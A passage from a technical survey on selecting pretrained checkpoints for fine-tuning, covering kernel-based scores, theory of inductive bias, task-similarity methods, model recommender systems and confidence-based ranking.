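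In the linearised model, then, a checkpoint suits a task if the task's labels align with the leading directions of the checkpoint's kernel. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, work out a case where the effect of alignment is easy to see. Their network is linear and extremely wide, and each task consists of predicting a number from the input's position along one direction. Pretraining on plentiful source data stretches the kernel along the source direction. If the stretch is very strong, their formula for the test error of a predictor trained on the frozen features simplifies to

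(1 − ν)(1 − α²)

where ν, below 1, is the number of target examples per input dimension, and α is the cosine of the angle between the source and target directions. Without pretraining the error would be 1 − ν. An α of 0.9 removes 81% of that error, while an α of 0.3 removes only 9%. With little source data, pretraining can make the error worse than starting from scratch, because the features also fit the noise in the source sample.

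### Label-gradient and label-feature correlation

At the start of training, the squared error falls at a rate proportional to rᵀΘr. Deshpande and colleagues replace r with the labels themselves to get their first score, label-gradient correlation (LGC):

**y**ᵀΘ**y** = Σᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ **y**ᵢ**y**ⱼ = Σₖ λₖ (**y** · vₖ)²

The sum adds a kernel entry when two inputs share a label and subtracts it when they don't. The final score is instead the Pearson correlation between the entries of Θ and those of a matrix with 1 for each pair of inputs that share a label and −1 for every other pair. This score can handle more than two classes, and networks with larger gradients don't automatically score higher.

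LGC measures training speed more directly than it measures test error. A low **y**ᵀΘ⁻¹**y** guarantees a high **y**ᵀΘ**y**, but the reverse is not true, because a small part of the labelling may lie along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue. That part barely affects LGC but greatly increases the estimate of test error.

Gradients also take a lot of compute. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and a signal from the layers above. If the two are uncorrelated, the activations alone contain the relevant information. Label-feature correlation (LFC) therefore replaces Θ with the inner products of the features just before the head. This replacement is exact for a linear probe, because the gradient of a linear head's output with respect to its weights is the feature vector. For full fine-tuning, LFC relies on both the linear approximation and the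 assumption that the activations and the signal from above are uncorrelated. LFC closely resembles PARC, which also compares pairs of inputs by features and by labels.

The test of both scores used 30 image networks, covering two architectures and eight source datasets, including food, company logos, aerial photographs and landmarks. The targets ranged from cassava leaves to defects in magnetic tiles, and accuracy was measured after full fine-tuning. The scores were computed from at most 25 labelled images per class. With LFC, LGC or LEEP, finding the best of the 30 networks took fewer than seven tries on average, and LFC had the highest average Spearman's rho of the methods compared. Relative to fine-tuning a single ImageNet network, scoring all 30 networks took 8.65 times as long with LGC, 0.41 times as long with LFC and 0.02 times as long with LEEP, while fine-tuning all 30 took 48 times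 as long.

In 2021, this was one of the first comparisons of selection methods on the same set of networks. It didn't include the simple classifiers that later beat most dedicated scores in tests by Bolya and colleagues. Its lasting contribution is the derivation, which shows what this kind of score measures and when it should fail.

### How linear is real fine-tuning?

Deshpande and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning stays close to the linear model. This is plausible because fine-tuning usually moves the weights much less than pretraining does. But Li, Grandvalet and Davoine found in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) that some weights move far from their initial values. Penalizing the squared distance from the checkpoint gave them better accuracy than the usual penalty, which pulls weights towards zero.

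In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of penalty to keep fine-tuning nearly linear. They adapted RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. On a task of classifying film reviews by sentiment, a moderate penalty cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, and accuracy hardly changed (91.2% against 91.6%). The distance between the outputs of the real and linearised models fell only from 2.79 to 2.30. A penalty five times as strong reduced that distance to 1.71, but accuracy dropped to 89.3%.

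The linear model is thus a useful approximation, but it leaves a noticeable error even in limited fine-tuning. In its summary of the theory for language models, *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) similarly says that fine-tuning with prompts can behave like a kernel method under specific conditions. Full fine-tuning with a large learning rate can depart further from the linear model. The kernel then changes during training, and how well it matches the task depends partly on those changes.

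### Reusing features and learning new ones

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact account of how features change in a deliberately simple network, the diagonal linear network. Each input coordinate has its own path to the output. The path multiplies the coordinate by a hidden weight w and then by an output weight v, and the network adds up the results. (Each path has a positive and a negative copy, so that the network can start with an output of zero.) The product of w and v is the coordinate's coefficient β. Here a "feature" is an input coordinate, and a task is a set of coefficients, most of them zero.

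Pretraining fits the source task perfectly. The researchers then keep the hidden weights, reset the output weights, and train both layers on the target. Three numbers describe the initialisation:

- c = w² + v² is the absolute scale of the weights before pretraining.
- λ = (w² − v²)/c is the relative scale, between −1 and 1. Near −1, the hidden layer starts much smaller than the output layer.
- γ is the size of the new output weights at the start of fine-tuning.

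With few target examples, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that fine-tuning selects the set with the lowest total penalty, where each coordinate's penalty depends on its new coefficient z and a threshold s. With γ at zero,

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_PT/c)²))

where β_PT is the coefficient the coordinate had after pretraining. When z is well below s, the penalty is about z²/2s. This favours spreading the work over many coordinates, and it makes coordinates with a large s cheap to use. When z is well above s, the penalty grows almost in proportion to z, which favours using few coordinates. A coordinate that mattered in pretraining has a large β_PT and so a large s.

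Two measures describe the resulting bias. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty grows when z grows by 1%, and it ranges from 1 (a strong preference for few features) to 2 (no such preference). Pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when β_PT grows by 1%, and it ranges from −1 (a strong preference for features from pretraining) to 0 (no such preference). The table applies the formulas to one of the paper's settings, with c = 0.001, γ = 0 and coefficients of 3.16. The last two columns are for an old feature, meaning one that pretraining used.

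| Relative scale λ | Penalty for an old feature | Penalty for a new feature | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 11.2 | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| −0.99 | 6.8 | 18.4 | 1.23 | −0.23 |

The penalty on a new feature is 15 times the penalty on an old one when the layers are balanced, but only 2.7 times when the hidden layer is small. A small hidden layer also biases the network more strongly toward using few features. The biases toward old features and toward few features can't both be at full strength, because the sum of their measures always lies between 1 and 2.

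This trade-off produces four regimes. Researchers call training "lazy" when the features stay fixed, as in the linearised model, and "rich" when they change to fit the task.

| Regime | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence | Initialisation | Target it suited best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Few features, all new |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | c near 0, λ near 1 | Same features as the source |
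| Lazy, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | Very large c or γ | None of those tested |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between 1 and 2 | Between −1 and 0 | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | A subset of the source features |

In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) earlier described the last of these regimes as "nested feature selection", in which the network picks a few useful features from those it learned in pretraining. They studied balanced layers with extremely small initial weights, where the two measures always add up to 1. Anguita and colleagues extend the analysis to other scales, which adds the regime where pretraining makes no difference.

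Lippl and Lindsey also showed that the scale of a finished checkpoint's weights affects fine-tuning. They pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two. Shrinking all the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy and made the network use fewer dimensions, nearly all inherited from pretraining, as nested feature selection predicts. A vision transformer already showed this pattern without rescaling, and both shrinking and enlarging its weights reduced accuracy.

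The most important result for checkpoint selection is that two checkpoints can solve the source task identically and still have different biases in fine-tuning. In the diagonal network, λ changes how each pretrained coefficient is split between the two layers without changing the coefficient itself. That split determines how readily the network reuses or replaces its features. Source validation would score two such checkpoints equally. A better criterion based on source data would need information beyond the loss at the saved weights, which motivates measures such as Munn and Wei's free energy.

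Anguita and colleagues also tested the theory on larger networks. In ResNet-18, scaling down the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, although the different scales did not always rank in the same order. Their transformer test comes closer to controlling how much the source and target tasks share. They pretrained a transformer with one hidden layer for a million steps on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it for 32,000 steps on modular addition (multiplication, according to one figure caption) with nine different moduli.

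| Relation to pretraining | Moduli | Features the network could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Seen | 33, 145, 194 | The relevant subset of those it learned |
| Partly shared | 55, 87, 97 | Those tied to shared prime factors |
| Unrelated | 49, 127, 169 | Perhaps some, but it may need new ones |

For example, 55 is 5 × 11, and the network had already trained on a multiple of each factor, 145 = 5 × 29 and 33 = 3 × 11. Over 25 random seeds, the unrelated moduli had noticeably higher validation error than the rest. Starting with smaller embedding weights, which shifts the relative scale towards −1, generally lowered the error. Some of the difference between groups may come from the moduli themselves, since each group has only three.

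These results support the theory's general direction for real networks, but not its exact formulas. The ResNet experiments don't control how many features the tasks share, and nobody can determine c or λ from a downloaded checkpoint as one can in the diagonal network. The dependence on the target does carry over to real networks. Each of three regimes suited a different kind of target best, so no setting of the weights gives a bias that is best for every task.

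### Why unlabelled inputs cannot settle the ranking

Suppose there are four photographs: (1) a robin perching, (2) a robin flying, (3) a gull perching and (4) a gull flying. Checkpoint A groups them by species, pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Checkpoint B groups them by activity, pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. In each checkpoint's kernel, a photograph has similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with its partner and 0 with the other two.

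Θ_A =
| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Swapping photographs 2 and 3 turns this into B's kernel. Both have eigenvalues 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2, so any score based only on the spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) gives a tie. The labels break it:

| Task | Labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 | **y**ᵀΘ**y** for A | **y**ᵀΘ**y** for B | Estimated test error for A | Estimated test error for B |
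|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | +, +, −, − | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Activity | +, −, +, − | 0.8 | 7.2 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Neither | +, −, −, + | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |

The score (1/n) **y**ᵀΘ⁻¹**y** is an estimate of the test error, so lower is better. For the species task, checkpoint A suits the labels, and checkpoint B would take nine times as long to fit them. For the activity task, the reverse is true.

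The two checkpoints also generalise differently from the same data, even though they have the same spectrum. Suppose the only labels available are + for photograph 1 and − for photograph 4, which are correct for both the species task and the activity task. Starting from outputs of zero, the linearised version of A labels photograph 2 as + and photograph 3 as −. The linearised version of B does the opposite, so the two disagree on every unlabelled photograph.

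A label-free criterion may use far more than the spectrum. It could rank A higher based on every weight, or on how each grouping compares with the colours in the pictures. But it would then rank A higher for both tasks, and that ranking would be wrong for one of them. More unlabelled photographs wouldn't help, since every new bird also has both a species and an activity.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' results illustrate how little a spectrum can reveal by itself. They bound the training error left after regularised, linearised fine-tuning, using only the kernel's largest and smallest eigenvalues and the length of **y**. Every vector of n labels of +1 or −1 has length √n, so the bounds are identical for all the tasks in the table. In their experiments, the ratio of the two eigenvalues, slightly regularised, tracked differences between datasets. When they trained the same parts of the network,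 it fell from 2,320 on the hardest of four tasks to about 10 on the easiest, which used IMDb film reviews. But on that easiest task, the ratio varied from about 10 to 5,899 depending on which parts they trained, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. They varied the dataset and the parts of one network that they trained, so the experiments don't test whether the ratio can rank checkpoints.

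### The assumption that makes label-free criteria possible

To rank A and B without labels, one needs some belief about which labellings are likely. In the linearised model this belief takes a simple form. If the true labels are unknown, the expected value of LGC before normalisation is

E[**y**ᵀΘ**y**] = Σᵢⱼ Θᵢⱼ E[**y**ᵢ**y**ⱼ]

With two classes, E[**y**ᵢ**y**ⱼ] is the probability that inputs i and j share a label, minus the probability that they don't. A label-free version of LGC therefore needs an estimate of how likely each pair of inputs is to share a label. If all 16 labellings of the photographs are equally likely, the expected value is 4 for both checkpoints. If 80% of users want to identify species and 20% want to identify the activity, it is 5.9 for A and 2.1 for B.

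The most common source of such an estimate is the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs close together in a good checkpoint's feature space usually belong to the same class. It can justify preferring A to a third checkpoint, C, in which every photograph has similarity 1 with itself and 0 with the others. C has no clusters, so its **y**ᵀΘ**y** is 4 and its estimated test error is 1 for every task. A is better (7.2 and 0.56) if the classes follow its clusters, but much worse (0.8 and 5) if they cut across them. Tight clusters therefore help only when they match the classes, just as the LSTM's meta-learned weights helped with small moduli and hurt with larger ones.

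The cluster assumption still doesn't determine whether A or B is better, because their clusters are equally tight. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that the target classes resemble the source classes, or that a grouping shared by many independently trained checkpoints is more likely to be the one people ask about. For checkpoints from a single training run, one can instead assume, as Guiroy and colleagues do, that target error falls to a minimum and then rises. Each label-free method relies on some assumption of this kind and will work on tasks where it holds.

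The benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues included one label-free score, based on how sparse a network's features are (how many of their values are close to zero). The networks selected with this score did better after fine-tuning than those chosen by LFC or LEEP when the full target datasets were used, but worse when there were only a few training examples per class. Sparsity was evidently informative about these networks, but less so when fine-tuning had few labels to correct a poor match.

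Full fine-tuning changes the features, so the assumption must also hold after that change. Masked autoencoders separate classes weakly before fine-tuning but can be among the most accurate networks afterwards. A criterion that rewards tight clusters would therefore rank them too low, even on tasks where classes do follow clusters.

Unlabelled inputs can't show whether the assumption holds for a particular task, but a few labels sometimes can. If the task is known to be either species or activity, labelling photographs 1 and 2 is enough. If the labels match, the task is species and checkpoint A is better. If they differ, the task is activity and checkpoint B is better.

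## Can similarity to earlier tasks replace target labels?

If a new task resembles an old one, the checkpoint that did best on the old task is a sensible choice for the new one. This reasoning requires labels for the old tasks, on which someone has already tested the candidates, but not for the new one. Its simplest form is a weighted average of past results:

Ĝ(θᵢ, t) = Σ_s w(s, t) G(θᵢ, s)

Here G(θᵢ, s) is the accuracy that checkpoint i reached on an earlier task s, and Ĝ(θᵢ, t) is its predicted accuracy on the new task t. The weights w(s, t) sum to 1 and are largest for the earlier tasks that most resemble t.

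Suppose checkpoint A scored 80% at telling owls apart and 60% at telling lorries apart, while B scored 70% and 90%. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 80% to 70%. If the new task is to identify hawks and the owl task gets 90% of the weight because it is more similar, A has the higher average, 78% to 72%. The choice therefore depends on how one measures similarity, which has to be done without the new task's labels.

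### Distance between datasets

The similarity measure that takes the least compute uses a probe network, a single pretrained network that processes every dataset. It represents each dataset by the average of its feature vectors and treats two datasets as similar if their averages are close. Li and colleagues use a distance of this kind in TransferGraph, their system for choosing among 185 image models and 163 text models. They use an ImageNet network as the probe for images and the language model GPT-Neo for text. Each new dataset goes through the probe only once, however many candidate models there are.

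An average discards a lot of information. The earth mover's distance keeps more by treating each dataset as a set of piles of earth and measuring the least work needed to turn one set into the other. The usual version makes one pile per class, so it needs labels.

Wallace, Wu and Hariharan (2021), in *Can We Characterize Tasks Without Labels or Features?*, compared both distances with more elaborate methods on 50 species-identification tasks, each covering one biological order or family, such as woodpeckers or frogs. They took each task in turn as the target and used each method to choose one of the specialist networks for the other 49 tasks. They then froze the chosen network and trained a linear head, so the results are for frozen features and not for fine-tuning.

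| Method | Needs target labels? | Needs a pretrained probe? | Extra error compared with the best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | No | 59.5% |
| Earth mover's distance | Yes | Yes | 51.3% |
| Average features | No | Yes | 39.2% |
| Task Tangent Kernel | Yes | No | 21.4% |
| PseudoTask, ImageNet probe | No | Yes | 20.4% |
| PseudoTask, Places365 probe | No | Yes | 10.0% |
| Task2Vec | Yes | Yes | 8.9% |

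Extra error of 50% means 1.5 times as many mistakes as the best specialist would make. Choosing a specialist by average features beat choosing at random, but did worse than always using a general ImageNet network, which had 30.2% extra error.

### PseudoTask and Task Tangent Kernel

The more successful methods compare what tasks demand of a network. Task2Vec, an earlier method, trains a linear head on the probe using the task's labels, then measures how sensitive the predictions are to each of the probe's weights. The measure is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix,

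F = E[ ∇ log p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x)ᵀ ]

where the gradient is taken over the weights and y is drawn from the network's own predictions. Averaging these sensitivities within each filter of the network gives a vector, the task's embedding. Two tasks have similar embeddings if they depend on the same filters.

PseudoTask, the label-free version by Wallace and colleagues, replaces the labels with another classifier's guesses.

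1. Run the unlabelled images through a pretrained classifier and record the probability of each of its classes. These probabilities serve as soft labels, however irrelevant the classes are.
2. Set the probe's head to zero and train it to reproduce the soft labels.
3. Compute the Task2Vec embedding with the soft labels in place of real ones.
4. Choose the specialist whose task a has the smallest value of d(a, t) − α‖a‖, where d is a cosine distance between embeddings and t is the target.

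The term α‖a‖ favours specialists trained on harder tasks, which tend to have longer embeddings. A network trained on thousands of classes often transfers well to a similar task with two classes, but the reverse is less likely.

With a probe trained on Places365, a scene dataset, PseudoTask nearly matched Task2Vec. The soft labels were almost unrelated to the species. Their adjusted mutual information with the true labels, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance, was at most 0.05. PseudoTask must therefore capture mostly the kind of image rather than the labelling task.

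The choice of probe mattered greatly. An ImageNet probe led to twice as much extra error as a Places365 probe, although ImageNet networks usually transfer better. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet classifier's overconfident guesses let a few large values dominate the embedding. Without labels, a user would have had no obvious reason to pick the better probe. With a randomly initialised probe, PseudoTask did worse than random choice.

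Task Tangent Kernel (TTK) addresses the opposite problem. It needs no pretrained probe, but it does need target labels, so it is not a label-free criterion. It starts from the idea that two tasks are similar if they would push an untrained network in the same direction:

k(a, b) = (1/N) Σᵢ cos( gᵢ(a), gᵢ(b) )

Here gᵢ(a) is the gradient of a loss on task a at the weights of random network i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. The loss is low when features of the same class are close together and the features of the whole dataset are spread out. TTK applies the idea behind the neural tangent kernel to whole tasks instead of single inputs. Its extra error was less than half that of Task2Vec with a random probe (48.7%), and most of the gain came from averaging over many random networks. Wallace and colleagues leave to future work a method that needs neither labels nor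 pretrained features.

Finding the most similar earlier task, as all these methods try to do, is of little use if a general-purpose model beats every specialist. This happened on a second benchmark, where each task was to identify one manufacturer's car models. PseudoTask had 18.2% extra error and Task2Vec 14.2%, against 28.2% for random choice, but the general ImageNet network made 5.9% fewer errors than even the best specialist.

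### Learning from past fine-tuning runs

Choosing the specialist with the nearest source task doesn't use any record of how the candidates performed on other tasks. People who fine-tune many models accumulate such records, and a system can learn from them much as a shop's recommender system learns which products to suggest.

Li, Fowlkes and colleagues built a recommender of this kind at Amazon and trained it on thousands of past fine-tuning jobs (*Guided Recommendation for Model Fine-Tuning*). Its inputs are each model's architecture family, input size, number of parameters, computing cost and pretraining data, and each dataset's number of images, number of classes and difficulty. The difficulty score is computed with a fixed network and the target labels, so the system is label-free only if that feature is left out.

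They tried two ways of predicting accuracy from these features. One was linear regression, which has a serious limitation here. A feature that describes only the dataset raises or lowers every model's predicted accuracy by the same amount, so it can't change their order. A linear regression on separate model and dataset features therefore gives the same ranking for every new task. The other, a factorisation machine, adds a term for every pair of features:

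S(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (uᵢ · uⱼ) zᵢzⱼ

The z's are the features of both the model and the dataset, and each feature i has a learned vector uᵢ. The last sum lets the recommender learn, for example, that large models gain more from large datasets. In tests with 22 models and 40 tasks, the recommender clearly outperformed scores such as LogME and PARC when the history included relevant tasks.

TransferGraph represents the history as a graph whose nodes are models and datasets. An edge between two datasets records their similarity, and an edge between a model and a dataset records either the model's accuracy on that dataset or a label-based score such as LogME. Node2Vec takes random walks through the graph and gives each node a vector of 128 numbers. Nodes that often appear close together on these walks get similar vectors. A regression model then learns to predict accuracy from these vectors,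 basic facts about the model and dataset, and the distance between the model's source data and the target. Because this distance depends on both the model and the target, even a linear regression can rank models differently for different targets.

To imitate a new task, Li and colleagues removed every edge in their graph between the target dataset and the models, leaving only the target's similarity to other datasets. The predictions then used no target labels. Across 16 datasets, half image and half text, they report a correlation between predictions and accuracy after full fine-tuning up to 32% higher than earlier methods achieved. The 16 exclude datasets on which all the models did about equally well. Adding the graph helped little on CIFAR-100, where some models with middling results elsewhere did badly.

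They also repeated the text experiments with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A graph built from full fine-tuning results predicted LoRA accuracy almost as well as one built from LoRA results. When scores such as LogME replaced the fine-tuning history entirely, the average correlation on image datasets was 0.47.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-Trained Model Recommendation for Downstream Fine-tuning*, use a method that online shops apply to customers and products. Their system, Fennec, starts from a table P with a row for each model and a column for each earlier task, and factorises it:

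P ≈ M Dᵀ

Each row of M is a short vector for a model, and each row of D is a short vector for a task. The predicted score is the inner product of the model's vector and the task's vector. A new task has no column in P, so Fennec runs a sample of the task's unlabelled images through CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions, and predicts the task's vector from the CLIP features. It never runs the candidate models on the new images. To save compute, Fennec fills P with estimates from Fisher discriminant analysis, a label-based method applied to frozen features, instead of fine-tuned accuracies.

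Fennec adds a second prediction from a linear regression on separate descriptions of the model and the dataset. Like the Amazon system's linear regression, this one ranks the models in essentially the same order for every target. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with fine-tuned accuracy on two benchmarks: the 32 networks from Bolya and colleagues, and a new set of 105 networks that took about 28,000 GPU hours to fine-tune.

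| Method | Needs target labels? | 32 networks | 105 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEEP | Yes | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| LogME | Yes | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| SFDA | Yes | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Fennec, regression only | No | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Fennec, task similarity only | No | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Fennec, both | No | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Matching the best label-based scores without labels is impressive, but much of the correlation comes from identifying models that are good in general. On the 32 networks, the part that ignores the task already reaches a correlation of 0.54. Each prediction of a new task's vector also used only five earlier tasks, because that benchmark has six targets.

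### ModelLens

Fennec and TransferGraph still need some target inputs. ModelLens, the system by Cai and colleagues that learns from published results, needs only a description of the dataset, the type of task and the metric. For each candidate model, it uses the name, description, size and architecture family, plus a vector learned for that model if it was in the training records.

The predicted score has two parts. One depends only on the model's size and family and captures general quality. The other depends on the model, dataset, task and metric together. Published results use thousands of metrics, so Cai and colleagues train ModelLens mainly to rank models correctly within each combination of dataset, task and metric. During training they randomly hide the identity of 10% of the models and datasets, so the system must also learn from descriptions.

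They tested it on 609 datasets left out of training and, separately, on 375 models released after those in the training records. The scores are weighted Kendall's taus.

| Method | New datasets | New models |
|---|---|---|
| ModelLens | 0.745 | 0.402 |
| ZAP, an earlier neural predictor | 0.253 | 0.307 |
| Nearest datasets by Task2Vec | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| Model size | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Number of downloads | −0.104 | −0.296 |

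ModelLens ranked the best model first on roughly 30% of the new datasets. It did best on speech recognition (0.83) and worst on reranking search results (0.50), where a model's success depends more on narrow specialisation than on its size or family.

These figures measure how well ModelLens predicts published scores, not how well it identifies the best checkpoint to fine-tune. The records mix fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted, and a model already tuned for a benchmark may score well on it without being a good base for further training. A more relevant test used eight image datasets and the usual protocol for evaluating scores such as LogME. Without running any candidate, ModelLens had an average weighted tau of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for NCE, 0.23 for LogME and 0.20 for asking GPT-5 to recommend a model. When Cai and colleagues also gave it features from running each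 candidate on the target data, the average rose to 0.61. A single pass over the data evidently supplies a lot of information that descriptions and past results lack.

### Choosing from class names alone

Researchers have studied selection from text most closely for vision-language models such as CLIP. These models have one backbone for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. They can classify images without fine-tuning (zero-shot classification). The text backbone encodes each class name, and each image gets the class whose name has the features closest to its own. These studies measure zero-shot accuracy, but the best zero-shot model is not necessarily the best one to fine-tune.

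*LOVM* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem of language-only vision model selection and introduces a benchmark of 35 models and 23 datasets. The user supplies a short description of the task and a list of class names. GPT-3.5 then writes 50 deliberately confusing captions for each class, which the method uses in place of images. If a model's text backbone matches most captions to the right class, the model may also do well on real images. Other scores measure how well the captions of different classes separate and how close each class name is to its synonyms. A linear model fitted on the benchmark's other datasets uses all these scores to predict how the models will rank.

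The text scores were weak on their own. On average, they identified about 26% of the true top five models, compared with 14% for random guessing. Ranking by ImageNet accuracy identified 50%, and adding the text scores raised this only to 54%.

*Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for the difficulty. The first is the modality gap. Even in a well-trained model, image and caption features form separate clusters, so captions are poor substitutes for images. The second is the capability gap between a model's overall rank and its rank on a particular dataset. Among 43 models tested on 23 datasets, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 38.86 places.

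That figure exaggerates the second problem, because it depends only on each model's two most extreme results. If the rankings on the 23 datasets were unrelated, the average difference would be about 39.3. But choosing models by ImageNet accuracy finds half of the top five, so the rankings are related.

Their method, SWAB, borrows information from earlier datasets to reduce both gaps.

1. Compare the class names of the target with those of the earlier datasets. Pairing two classes has a low cost if their names have similar meanings.
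2. Use optimal transport, the calculation behind the earth mover's distance, to find the cheapest way of distributing the target classes over the earlier ones. The result is a matrix of weights. A target class such as "hawk" might draw mostly on "eagle" and "owl".
3. For each model, measure the average difference between image features and text features in every earlier class. Combine these differences using the weights, and add the result to the features of the target captions, which moves them closer to where images would be. Compute the text scores from the corrected captions.
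4. Combine the models' rankings on the earlier classes using the same weights.
5. Merge the rankings from steps 3 and 4.

Step 4 is the weighted average from the start of this section, applied to ranks and to single classes instead of whole tasks. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, retested SWAB after fixing two errors that had let target results leak into the original tests. SWAB found 47% of the top five, against 41% for Zohar and colleagues' method, but SWAB's first choice was no better.

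### Does similarity identify the right tasks?

To test the reasoning itself, Kwon and colleagues also predicted each model's regret on a new task by averaging its regret on earlier tasks, with more weight on similar ones. Their similarity measure uses only text and has three parts: whether the images are of the same broad kind, how close the class names are in meaning, and how fine the distinctions between classes are. They then changed the weights and compared the average regret over 22 targets.

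| Weights on earlier tasks | Average regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Three-part similarity | 4.66 |
| Equal | 5.83 |
| All on the most similar task | 6.43 |
| Similarity of class names only | 6.52 |
| Three-part similarity without fineness of distinctions | 8.22 |
| Three-part similarity, shuffled at random | 9.08 |

Shuffling the weights keeps them just as unequal but puts them on the wrong tasks, and the regret nearly doubles. Similar tasks therefore carry useful information. But the benefit over equal weights is about one point, and most other similarity measures did worse than ignoring similarity. A user without target labels can't check which measure suits the new task, although Kwon and colleagues tune how strongly to favour similar tasks by treating each earlier task as if it were new.

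The most obvious danger is that two tasks can have similar inputs but different labels. Average features and PseudoTask use only the inputs, so they rank the candidates in the same order whether the task is to identify a bird's species or its activity. Wallace and colleagues tested this on the half of their tasks that came from a collection of bird photographs, changing the label from species to breast pattern. PseudoTask had 9.3% extra error on these tasks, compared with 12.6% for both Task2Vec and random choice. They conclude that the domain of the images may matter more than the exact meaning of the labels. The test was mild, however. Random choice did nearly as well, and the specialists for those birds also used breast-pattern labels, so no method had to choose between a species specialist and a breast-pattern specialist for the same birds.

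Text is a better basis for comparing tasks, because class names show what the model has to predict. SWAB and ModelLens can each rank models differently for "robin, gull" and "perching, flying", even if the photographs are identical. Cai and colleagues report a similar case with NGQA, a set of three nutrition tasks. The best model differed between the tasks, and the model that ModelLens recommended beat the default, GPT-4o-mini, on all three.

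### Popular models and new ones

Public records cover popular models and benchmarks far better than others, and Cai and colleagues list this bias among ModelLens's limitations. ModelLens does more than rank models by popularity, since ranking by downloads did worse than chance. But the 609 test datasets come from the same public sources as the training records, so the test can't measure how well ModelLens would rank models that nobody evaluates, or models that people evaluate only on tasks those models do well.

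A new kind of model has no record. To test ModelLens on such models, Cai and colleagues removed 13 families of language models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, from its training records and used it to rank their members. The weighted tau fell from 0.157 to −0.075, so the overall ordering was slightly worse than random. The top ten still included the best model in 78% of cases, compared with 77% for a version trained on all families.

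They reply that a good shortlist matters more than the exact order of similar models. This is reasonable for someone who can try ten models, but trying them requires labels. The shortlist was also not very selective, since the tests had an average of only 18 candidates each. The loss is clearer when only one model can be picked. ModelLens ranked the best model first 21% of the time with the families' records and 16% without them. Without those records, the top of the ranking was nearly as good for Yi and Granite but much worse for DeepSeek and OLMo, whose strengths probably differ more from those of older models.

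Other systems handle new models less easily. TransferGraph has to retrain whenever someone adds a model or dataset, and Fennec needs scores for a new model on the earlier tasks before it can place the model among the others.

Checkpoints from a single training run are even harder to choose between. They share an architecture, a size, a pretraining dataset and usually a description, so ModelLens can barely distinguish them unless each has its own published results. A laboratory could produce such results by fine-tuning every saved checkpoint on a range of earlier tasks, then weight them by each task's similarity to the new one. That would need no target labels, but these systems were tested on model zoos, where the candidates differ far more than two checkpoints from the same run.

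## Can the candidates' own predictions replace target labels?

Even if a candidate has no record on earlier tasks, practitioners can run it on the unlabelled target inputs and check how confident its predictions are, how often they match those of the other candidates, or whether the inputs resemble its training data.

Confidence and agreement are meaningful only if every candidate already classifies the target's classes, as when a hospital chooses among finished pneumonia detectors. Someone choosing a checkpoint to fine-tune will usually discard the candidates' heads. If an ImageNet network is 90% sure that a tissue scan shows a jellyfish, that confidence is weak evidence of how well its backbone will learn to recognise tumours. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) makes the same distinction. The scores it reviews for predicting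 accuracy after fine-tuning all need target labels, while its own label-free method ranks models for use as they are. Most of the evidence on confidence and agreement is therefore about choosing a model to deploy.

### Confidence

Average confidence is the mean probability that a classifier gives to its own top answer:

AC = (1/n) Σᵢ max_c p(c | xᵢ)

Thresholded confidence is the share of inputs whose top probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold is usually set so that, on labelled source data, this share equals the classifier's accuracy. Entropy, −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x), uses all the class probabilities and is low when one class has nearly all the probability.

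A classifier can become more confident without changing any of its answers. Doubling the raw outputs of a two-class classifier raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.69, which improves its scores for average confidence and entropy but not its accuracy. A classifier that puts every input in the same class with complete certainty gets a perfect score on both measures. Setting a confidence threshold on source data corrects for general overconfidence only if confidence and accuracy are related in the same way on the target data as on the source data.

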